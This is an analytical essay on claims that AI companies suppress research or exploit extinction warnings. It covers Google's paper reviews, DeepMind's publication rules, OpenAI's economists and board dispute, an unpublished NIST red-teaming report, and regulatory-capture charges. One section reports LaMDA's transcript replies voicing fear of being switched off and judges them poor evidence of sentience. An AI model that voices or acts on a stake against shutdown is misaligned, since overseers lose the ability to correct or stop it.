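Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had also tightened its control over other papers. Google's standard review looked for problems such as leaked trade secrets, and the company had added another review for "sensitive topics", which three employees said began in June. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics. The dozens of sensitive topics included China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Reuters couldn't establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

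Reuters found three papers that authors had softened at Google's request. The best documented was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services like YouTube. Reuters saw a draft, and a source read its reporters internal correspondence in which a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they shouldn't hide from the real challenges. The draft raised concerns about disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation, whereas the published paper referred to promoting accurate information and fairness. The authors also removed every reference to Google products. The final version credited no Google researchers, and Reuters couldn't find out why.

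The evidence on the other two papers is weaker, since Reuters relied on one unnamed person for each change. One paper was edited to tone down a mention of mistakes by Google Translate. The other showed that a language model could reproduce personal data and copyrighted text it had learned from, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After more than 100 email exchanges with reviewers, its authors removed a passage on copyright and European privacy law, and Google published the rest. Lawyers have reason to dislike an employee's written opinion that the firm may be breaking the law, because a plaintiff would quote it. A regulator could still have worked out the legal problem from the published finding, but many other readers would have missed it.

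Google declined to comment on the story. Dean had said earlier that its researchers published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year. Judging the review would also require knowing how many papers the reviewers stopped or changed. Mitchell told Reuters that if Google blocked papers on grounds unrelated to good peer review, it had "a serious problem of censorship".

Two months later Google conceded part of the complaint. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) describes a recorded staff meeting in which Dean said the review "is and was confusing" and that he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Another executive said teams were trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risks, and that most papers wouldn't need extra vetting. According to Soga TV's *Google rethinks how it handles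 ‘sensitive’ employee exits*, Google also decided that its personnel department would review "sensitive" departures. None of the reported changes prevented managers from asking for a more positive tone.

Google fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021, after locking her out of its systems for five weeks. In a statement printed in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), it accused her of breaking its code of conduct and security policies, including by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data. Press reports in January had said that she was using a script to search her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Earlier in February, she had posted a long internal memo critical of Google, according to KTVZ's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team*. She described her treatment as punishment in a tweet quoted in Bloomberg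 News' *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga* (2021). She may well have both broken the security rules and been a critic Google was glad to lose. To judge why Google fired her, an outsider would need to know what the files were and whether Google fires other people for copying similar ones. Her dismissal is much weaker evidence of the suppression of research than the edits to the recommendation paper.

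### Blake Lemoine's sentient chatbot

In June 2022, Google engineer Blake Lemoine told the Washington Post that he believed the company's conversational model, LaMDA, was sentient. He had been testing the model for hateful or discriminatory language, and had taken his claim to executives in April, but they rejected it. He also published a transcript in which LaMDA's replies described feelings and a fear of being switched off. Google put him on leave and fired him in July, citing breaches of its confidentiality rules. It said its ethicists and technical staff had examined his claims and found that the evidence didn't support them.

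The transcript is poor evidence that LaMDA was sentient. LaMDA had learned from a great deal of human conversation, and people often talk about their feelings and dying, so it would probably have produced such talk whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine had also combined several conversations into one, and he told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. When the Post's reporter asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it replied that it was a dialogue agent. Lemoine said she had treated it like a robot and got the answer she wanted. But he had treated it like a person, so the same explanation accounts for his transcript.

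None of this proves that LaMDA felt nothing. But Google could have hidden a sentient system only if someone there knew or at least believed that it was sentient, and Lemoine wrote the only known internal document to that effect. Google hadn't hidden LaMDA itself, either. It demonstrated the model publicly in 2021 and published a technical paper on it months before Lemoine spoke out.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

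In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former researchers described a tougher vetting process, according to Ars Technica's *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Google had openly published the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most of its rivals, in 2017. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one current researcher said, in an excerpt quoted by Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

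Most of this is commercial secrecy about methods. The main complaint in The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) was that the restrictions would slow the whole field. In 2018, MIRI would have considered such a slowdown a benefit.

Three former researchers made the more serious claim that DeepMind was especially reluctant to release papers in which Google's Gemini looked worse than its competitors. One current employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had stopped a paper because it showed Gemini to be less capable or less safe than rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. If the paper was about safety, Gemini's users lost information they could have acted on. The same employee said that DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, in case it looked like retaliation. If DeepMind blocked both, its managers may simply have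 wanted to avoid public quarrels about whose model is worse, but users of both products still ended up knowing less.

DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company added that it doesn't block papers on security vulnerabilities but gives the affected firm time to fix them first. That doesn't fully answer the accusation, because a paper can show that Gemini is less safe than GPT-4 without revealing a security flaw. But the accusation comes from one anonymous employee, and the newspaper named neither the paper nor its authors.

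Counts of DeepMind's publications give only weak support to the claim that the company withheld research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found that its output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They suggest that DeepMind may have held papers back for competitive reasons, and that its shift from pure research to developing Gemini probably also contributed. But Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably fewer papers. Universities don't have a commercial product like Gemini to protect, so part of the fall probably has another cause, perhaps gaps in the database for recent years.

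### OpenAI's economists

In December 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* reported that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects on the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. Tom Cunningham, one of those who left, wrote that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". He resigned, unlike some of OpenAI's safety staff, whom the company dismissed. He went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*.

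Unnamed insiders and outside experts told WIRED that OpenAI now preferred to publish good news, such as a report that its products save users 40 to 60 minutes a day. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* connects this with the earlier departure of Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research. When he left in October 2024, Brundage said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him, though he also said some limits on publication are reasonable in industry. OpenAI disbanded his team when he left, Fortune (2024) reported, and moved its economic researchers under a new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. The team had studied how ready the company and the world were for much more capable AI.

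OpenAI pointed to Chatterji's appointment in its defence, and said it had expanded its economic research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that as the company putting AI into the world it also had to take responsibility for the outcomes. That is a respectable position for a manufacturer, but if researchers can't report job losses until the company has something to offer the people affected, the public will learn of those losses late or not at all.

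The press accounts don't identify any finished study of job losses that OpenAI refused to release. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether managers blocked findings, discouraged people from looking for them, or just had priorities that Cunningham disliked. OpenAI has published unwelcome estimates before. In 2023 its researchers estimated that about 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. The whistleblower support group AIWI states as fact that OpenAI "suppressed" research on economic harm, though it acknowledges that it contacted none of the companies on its list of cases. Cunningham's message is good evidence that one well-placed economist thought the work was turning into advocacy, but supporting AIWI's wording would take a draft and a record of a manager refusing to release it.

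### A government report that stayed unpublished

Governments can withhold findings too. In October 2024, about 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, red-teaming AI systems, which means trying to make them misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, ran the exercise with the organisation Humane Intelligence. The participants found 139 new ways to break the systems, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. WIRED reported in August 2025 that NIST had completed a report on the exercise around the end of Joe Biden's presidency but hadn't released it. Its sources said the agency feared clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

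This information existed, and dozens of people outside the government had seen some of it. The reason for withholding it is less certain. WIRED's sources said that officials expected trouble, but the sources produced no order to withhold the information, so self-censorship is the most likely description. One person who had worked at NIST said that publishing papers had been hard even under Biden, and compared the atmosphere to that around research on climate change or cigarettes. The delay didn't obviously serve the new administration, whose July 2025 AI plan called for the same kind of testing.

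### Counting funders and papers

A count can include people who never complained, unlike a list of known cases. One study counted academics who had received company funding, and another counted company researchers' publications.

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, used websites and CVs to check whether 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had won a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They then widened the search to any financial tie, such as a company fellowship during a doctorate or a past internship. They looked separately at the 49 professors who had published at least one paper on AI ethics between January 2015 and April 2020.

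The figure people tend to remember, that 97% of ethics authors had a tie, excludes the many authors whose websites gave too little information to tell. The last column of the table shows the lowest possible share, if none of those authors had ties, and the highest, if all of them did.

| Group | Kind of tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
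| All professors | Direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| All professors | Any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47–91% |
| Ethics authors | Direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |
| Ethics authors | Any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65–98% |

The true shares of authors with ties are probably lower than the published ones, because one internship listed on a website is enough to count as a tie, while ruling out ties requires a fuller record. Even so, at least 65% of the ethics authors had some tie.

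It's less clear that companies were targeting ethicists. Among the professors who worked on any kind of AI and whose funding was known, 48 of 83 (also 58%) had received money directly from companies. So the companies were apparently funding AI researchers in general, including those who wrote about ethics. Abdalla and Abdalla note this possible confounder, and say they can't prove intent without internal files like the tobacco industry's. They argue that money influences research without anyone planning it, because professors who need grants pick questions that funders like. That may be right, but counting funding ties can't test it. A test would have to compare what funded and unfunded professors went on to write. "Stochastic Parrots" is one small counterexample, since the conference that published it had taken Google's money in all three of the years that Abdalla and Abdalla checked.

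Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. They also searched the titles and abstracts of the whole collection for words connected with high-risk uses and with faults in products already on sale, covering topics such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, hallucinations and copyright. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

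Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with these subjects, compared with 6% of the universities'. The companies had 8 papers on misinformation, and the universities had 53. The companies had 6 papers on behavioural risks, such as flattery and persuasion, and the universities had 16, but none of those papers covered addiction or people's attachments to chatbots. Company safety research was mostly about testing models before release and about alignment, which means getting a model to do what its designers intend.

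The difference between companies and universities is real but small. Of the companies' 1,527 papers, 67 were on the high-risk subjects. At the universities' rate there would have been about 93, a shortfall of about 26 over five years. On accuracy, which includes hallucinations, the companies published 24 papers to the universities' 28, despite publishing fewer than half as many papers overall. They also gave a larger share of their output to safety and reliability as a whole, 16% compared with 12%. By these counts, therefore, nearly everyone neglected the high-risk subjects. University researchers have an excuse, because companies seldom let them see how people use the products.

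Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where companies discuss risks like persuasion, and their keyword search misses papers that use other words. They attribute the gaps in company research to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harms. In their view, companies keep usage data to themselves as an "economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure". These explanations are plausible, but the count of papers would be the same whether a company had never studied chatbot addiction, had studied it and withheld the results, or had reported them in a system card.

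A company's own records could show whether its review was biased against unflattering papers. They would list the papers submitted, the changes reviewers asked for, and the papers that never came out. The review would be biased if unflattering papers waited longer or failed more often than flattering ones of the same quality, and a manager's note could show whether anyone intended this. Reuters obtained a few such notes from Google in 2020, but outsiders have no complete set of records from any of these companies.

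## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the charge that they served the companies

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. Within three months, the idea that AI might wipe out humanity had moved from specialist blogs to the front pages. Some people took the events of that spring as proof that scientists had been holding back about the danger. Others noticed that the heads of AI companies were among those giving the warnings, and suspected that these executives wanted the public to be afraid.

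### Three warnings in ten weeks

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It described an "out-of-control race" between laboratories and demanded that outsiders be able to verify the pause. It also quoted OpenAI's recent statement that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and replied, "That point is now."

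Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 or so people to sign the letter, and the total later passed 31,000. The letter also asked governments for liability rules, money for safety research and new regulators, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet given Fortune a comment when it published its report, and no major laboratory paused.

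Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, announced on 1 May that he had left Google after a decade. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes a tweet in which he said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He also wrote in the tweet that Google "has acted very responsibly", WHDH reported.

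Hinton has since rejected as "a myth" the story, popular with the press, of an honest scientist who had to resign to tell the truth. In a 2025 podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, he said that he retired because he was 75 and kept forgetting things when he programmed, and that wanting to talk about risks at a particular meeting affected only the date. His boss had offered to let him stay, work on safety and say what he liked, but he felt he couldn't take Google's money without its interests influencing him. "Inevitably, you'll do self censorship," he said.

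By Hinton's own account, nobody at Google silenced him. Even "self-censorship" is only a loose description, because he describes a sense of obligation to his employer rather than a fear of what would happen to him if he spoke.

The third warning, on 30 May, was a single sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but no executives from Meta did, according to the organisers' post *Statement on AI Extinction*.

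The organisers thought people were keeping quiet about the most severe risks. It "can be difficult to voice concerns" about them, they wrote in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), and they hoped a short statement would overcome this difficulty. Vincent's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

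### What the signatures rule out

In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic put their names to a press release warning that AI might kill everyone. The broadest version of the suppression claim, that companies hide this general idea, therefore fails for these three, at least from that date.

The statement doesn't refute narrower versions of the claim that AI risk is hidden, because it contained no information about any product. Altman could sign it and OpenAI could still withhold a failed safety test. A chief executive's public warnings about extinction are also poor evidence that his engineers are allowed to say an upcoming model isn't ready. At the time, OpenAI was still asking departing staff to sign its restrictive exit agreements.

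### The case that fear pays

The accusation against the companies is strongest when it doesn't require anyone to lie. Even if Altman sincerely believes AI might end the world, when he says so he also tells investors that his product is extraordinarily powerful. The warning required little of the companies, because the May statement committed nobody to stop or even slow down. Frightened politicians then ask the people who understand the technology what to do, and those people work for the companies. If the politicians decide that developers need a licence, an established company can hire lawyers and apply, while a new one may give up. Meanwhile, Congress spends its limited time on a future catastrophe and doesn't take up the copyright, privacy and discrimination rules that would cost the companies money now.

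Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major made the last part of this argument in a joint reply to the pause letter, which had cited their "Stochastic Parrots" paper. They objected that the letter focused on imagined future minds while companies were exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power. Mitchell, whom Google had fired in 2021, was also angry that Hinton hadn't spoken out when Gebru lost her job. "He's skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off," she said in an Associated Press report that TRT World published as *Scientists warn of AI dangers but disagree on solutions*. Google's record helps their case, because its managers had refused to put the company's name on a paper about the faults of current language models, yet its executives signed a statement about extinction.

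Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team and once taught Altman, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that the biggest technology companies hoped to trigger strict regulation with the "bad idea that AI could make us ...". Business Insider summed up his charge as Big Tech "lying" to shut down competition, whereas SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) led with his view that people vastly exaggerate the threat. These charges differ because people can spread a bad idea that they believe, and calling them liars would require some sign that they don't believe it.

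On 29 October, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying". In the same post, quoted by Futurism, he accused them of attempting "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain. He didn't accuse Hinton and Bengio of lobbying, but he said they were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research, according to the text in DailyAI. He feared that a few companies on the American West Coast and in China would end up controlling what everyone reads and sees.

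The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reported that, in the same month, LeCun also blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" at the leading companies, which he said thought only they could develop AI safely. That explanation fits poorly with the charge of cynical lobbying, because an executive with a superiority complex believes what he says. LeCun's employer, Meta, also had a stake in the argument. It lets people download its Llama models, so restrictions on open models would have hurt it more than OpenAI.

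### Fellows in Congress

Also in October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy. The foundation gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places technology advisers in government and pays their salaries. More than a dozen Horizon fellows were working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading work on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

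Open Philanthropy also had ties to the companies that such rules would cover. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, where an Open Philanthropy officer sat on the board, and the foundation's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman, thought that using Horizon looked like an attempt to mask the program's backers.

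The foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and called it "misguided" to think money motivated its funders or grantees. The 2017 payment was a grant for safety work, so it bought no shares. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program pursued no policy goals and didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. However, Politico found a 2022 Open Philanthropy document inviting candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also welcomed ideological diversity.

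Much of the influence was public, although Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune, described it as covert. Horizon's website showed where fellows worked, and Open Philanthropy wrote on its site that they would help in "drafting legislation". American law lets nonprofits pay such salaries, and other organisations do the same. A better example of secrecy is an email that Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, sent to a network of policy groups in April. RAND is a think tank that received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring. Alstott sent the groups a detailed licensing proposal, said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff, and asked the recipients to keep it "off the public internet". RAND said that the document wasn't final and that funders don't influence its conclusions.

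There is also some sign that the message had an effect. After Alstott and others testified in September, Senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul". It's harder to show that the money changed what Romney heard. Alstott was already well known in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement close to Open Philanthropy, and a funder can pick people who already agree with it. Funding them still gives its side more voices in Washington. Moskovitz's pledge is a good answer to the suspicion of a profit motive, but Skaggs's complaint was about disclosure, and a senator should know who pays the person drafting his bill even if nobody stands to profit.

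### Sacks against Anthropic

Two years later the charge of regulatory capture came from the White House. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media). He wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's fears. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, answered that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

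The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things. Amodei (2025) gave a fuller answer a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. Anthropic had backed SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei wrote that the company sold its models to tens of thousands of startups and had no reason to damage them. He said it preferred a single federal standard to differing state laws, but didn't want to wait for Congress.

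"Principally responsible" looks like an exaggeration. Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, but so had many other organisations, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

Sacks repeated the capture charge in August 2026, after leaving the post. That month, after another investor criticised Anthropic on a podcast, Amodei wrote on X that the company tried to design rules that slowed the leading companies and gave smaller ones an advantage, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks then warned that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices known for issuing driving licences slowly, and that models would wait for approval while China's did not. Kahn thought this was a false choice. He argued that hygiene rules are probably easier for restaurant chains than for family businesses,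 but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

### What each company stood to gain

"Regulation" covers rules with very different winners, so the capture argument has to be tested one rule at a time.

| Company | Position | Possible gain | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Licences for advanced AI | Fewer new competitors | Needing permission for its own models |
| Anthropic, 2025 | SB 53 | Large rivals must publish their protocols | Compliance, and less freedom to stay silent |
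| Anthropic, 2026 | Safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models | Delays for rivals with downloadable models | Delays for its own models |
| Meta, 2023 | No rules that restrict open models | Freedom to keep releasing Llama | Little |

Altman's support for licences fits the accusation best. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, which would entrench them. Levine, by contrast, argued that rules for frontier models would burden only companies with vast resources.

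Who is right depends largely on which companies a rule exempts. Suppose, as an invented example, that complying with a rule costs every company $5 million a year. That is half the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million, but only 0.07% of the $7 billion a year that Anthropic was earning at its October 2025 pace. If the rule exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the startup pays nothing, and the heaviest burden is 1% of revenue, for a company that has just passed the threshold. Sacks's charge is therefore weak as a claim about SB 53's effect on startups. Anthropic did gain an advantage over its large rivals, because the law required them to publish a safety protocol, as Anthropic was already doing.

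LeCun was also wrong to treat the three chief executives as united on licensing, the rule that mattered most in 2023. Clark had tweeted that June that he opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

The 2026 proposal gives Sacks a better case. Amodei wanted mandatory testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones from startups and universities, Quartz (2026) reported. He also wanted a crackdown on companies that train their own models on the outputs of American ones. A company that gave away a model as good as Anthropic's would have to pass the tests, and that is the competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear. When 25 companies published a letter in July in favour of open-weights models, which anyone can download and run, Anthropic didn't sign. Amodei answered that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban", according to State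 of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic*. The tests might still be justified, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Anthropic has both safety and commercial reasons to support the rule, so we can't tell from its support which of them motivated it.

Companies' responses to specific bills are more revealing than their general calls for regulation. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety duties on developers of the largest models, and the governor vetoed it. If OpenAI was trying to frighten politicians into regulating, it still opposed this bill. Hinton said in NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* that the companies say they want regulation, but "if you suggest any particular regulation, they don't want it". Anthropic's support for SB 53 is an exception, and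 it has since asked for more, including civil penalties and government checks on companies' safety claims, in a post that also announced a political donation.

### Fears that came before the products

Altman and Sutskever wrote about the danger of AI years before they had chatbots to sell, which counts against the charge that executives invented it to sell them. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In a private email in January 2016, before OpenAI had any product, Sutskever worried about unscrupulous people building unsafe AI.

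This is good evidence against the crudest version of the charge. But OpenAI needed money and talented staff before it needed customers, and a mission to save the world helps attract both. Altman's later statements fit the cynical reading slightly better. In November 2023 he said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and his 2024 blog post on the future of AI didn't mention extinction. He may have changed his mind or stopped needing the argument. By September 2026 he was again calling for slower development, in support of an essay by Amodei.

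The advertising theory also does not easily explain why other technology executives with large AI businesses to promote dismissed the danger. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and two years later Jeff Bezos of Amazon called it overhyped. Gavin Baker, an investor, complained in 2026 that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to new data centres. Another investor, Michael Burry, suspected that the companies were using talk of doom to raise their valuations before selling shares to the public. Both investors could be right, because a warning that impresses shareholders may alarm people who live next to a data centre. Still, the warnings are less valuable as advertising if they drive away customers and voters.

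### Does the motive matter?

A speaker's profit motive affects how far to trust the warning, but not whether AI could cause a catastrophe. If Altman would have signed the extinction statement whether or not the danger was real, his signature is evidence of neither danger nor safety. Readers still have to consider the arguments and the other signatories, such as Bengio. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, only he had never taken a job at a large technology company.

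Financial interest is also a reason to discount what people say when they claim there is nothing to fear. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, said in September 2026 that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. He also claimed that companies calling for a slowdown were really "asking to be relieved of the laws we do have", according to Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*. Hinton replied that Huang had a large financial interest in not slowing down, because he wants to sell more chips. Hinton put the risk of catastrophic harm at 10–20%, but admitted this was more of a "gut feeling" than a scientific estimate, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*.

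In October, Huang said of the 10–20% estimate, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," as quoted in Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). The objection is fair, but an estimate of 0% has no better scientific basis and requires much more confidence.

### What executives say in private

Hinton makes the opposite accusation to Ng's. In the 2025 podcast he said that many people in big companies understood the risks but were "downplaying" them in public. He made an exception for Hassabis, who he thought really wanted to do something about them. In November 2026, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he told the Guardian he believed that Zuckerberg, Musk and Altman understand the risks but would rather make money.

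Hinton spent a decade at Google, so he may well have heard colleagues say things they wouldn't repeat in public. But he described no such conversation in the podcast, and none of the three men he later named runs Google. Two of them are odd examples of people who hide their fears, since Musk has warned about AI for more than a decade and Altman put his worst fear on his blog. If Hinton is right about them, they are reckless, which is a serious charge but different from concealment.

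Zuckerberg fits better, because he has dismissed the danger in public. In his book *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz describes a 2014 meeting where Zuckerberg tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. If the account is accurate, Zuckerberg was trying to manage what politicians heard. But he may have done so because he thought Musk was wrong, and nothing in the story suggests that he was privately afraid.

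Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, said that people building AI "earnestly" believe it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He had also worked at OpenAI, so he was in a position to know what colleagues said. His claim is evidence of fear inside the laboratories, but it doesn't show that the companies' private views differed from their public ones, since their leaders had signed the 2023 statement. To show that, Hinton would need a message in which an executive admits to a danger that the executive was denying in public at the time.

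## Exit agreements at OpenAI and the "right to warn", 2023 to 2024

On 17 November 2023, less than six months after Sam Altman signed the extinction statement, OpenAI (2023) announced that he was leaving as chief executive. It attributed his departure to a review that had found him "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but the directors gave no examples.

Candour mattered more at OpenAI than at most companies because a nonprofit controlled the business, and its directors were supposed to put the benefit of humanity ahead of profit. They couldn't do that if the chief executive misled them about safety. Four directors removed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University. Most of OpenAI's staff then threatened to quit. Altman came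 back after five days, and most of the directors left the board.

### What the directors say Altman didn't tell them

Toner gave some examples on a podcast in May 2024. According to Fortune (2024), she said that Altman had spent years withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying". She said that the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and that Altman hadn't told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies, while he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI.

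Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. She said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about how OpenAI released ChatGPT (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a neutral witness, but Toner had given much the same account two years earlier. According to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, Toner wasn't surprised at the time because she was used to the board knowing little.

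The ChatGPT story shows that Altman communicated badly with his board, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI hid a danger from the public. The public could try ChatGPT as soon as the directors heard of it, and OpenAI was already selling access to similar models.

McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly claimed OpenAI's legal department had excused GPT-4 Turbo from review by an internal safety board. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, testified about a similar episode, possibly the same one. She checked Altman's account with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its top lawyer, found that their accounts differed, and sent the model for review to be safe. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said in her deposition that the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could believe Altman.

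OpenAI's main answer came in March 2024, when the law firm WilmerHale finished a review of Altman's firing for the new board. According to OpenAI's summary, the old board had lost trust in him but had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI published only the summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers dealt with the dispute over safety reviews.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy. "I believe so," he replied, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Asked whether he had misled people in business, he said, "I do not think so," DW reported. After three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, Fortune (2026) reported. It didn't rule on the merits, so it didn't have to decide whom to believe.

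### The rumour about Q*

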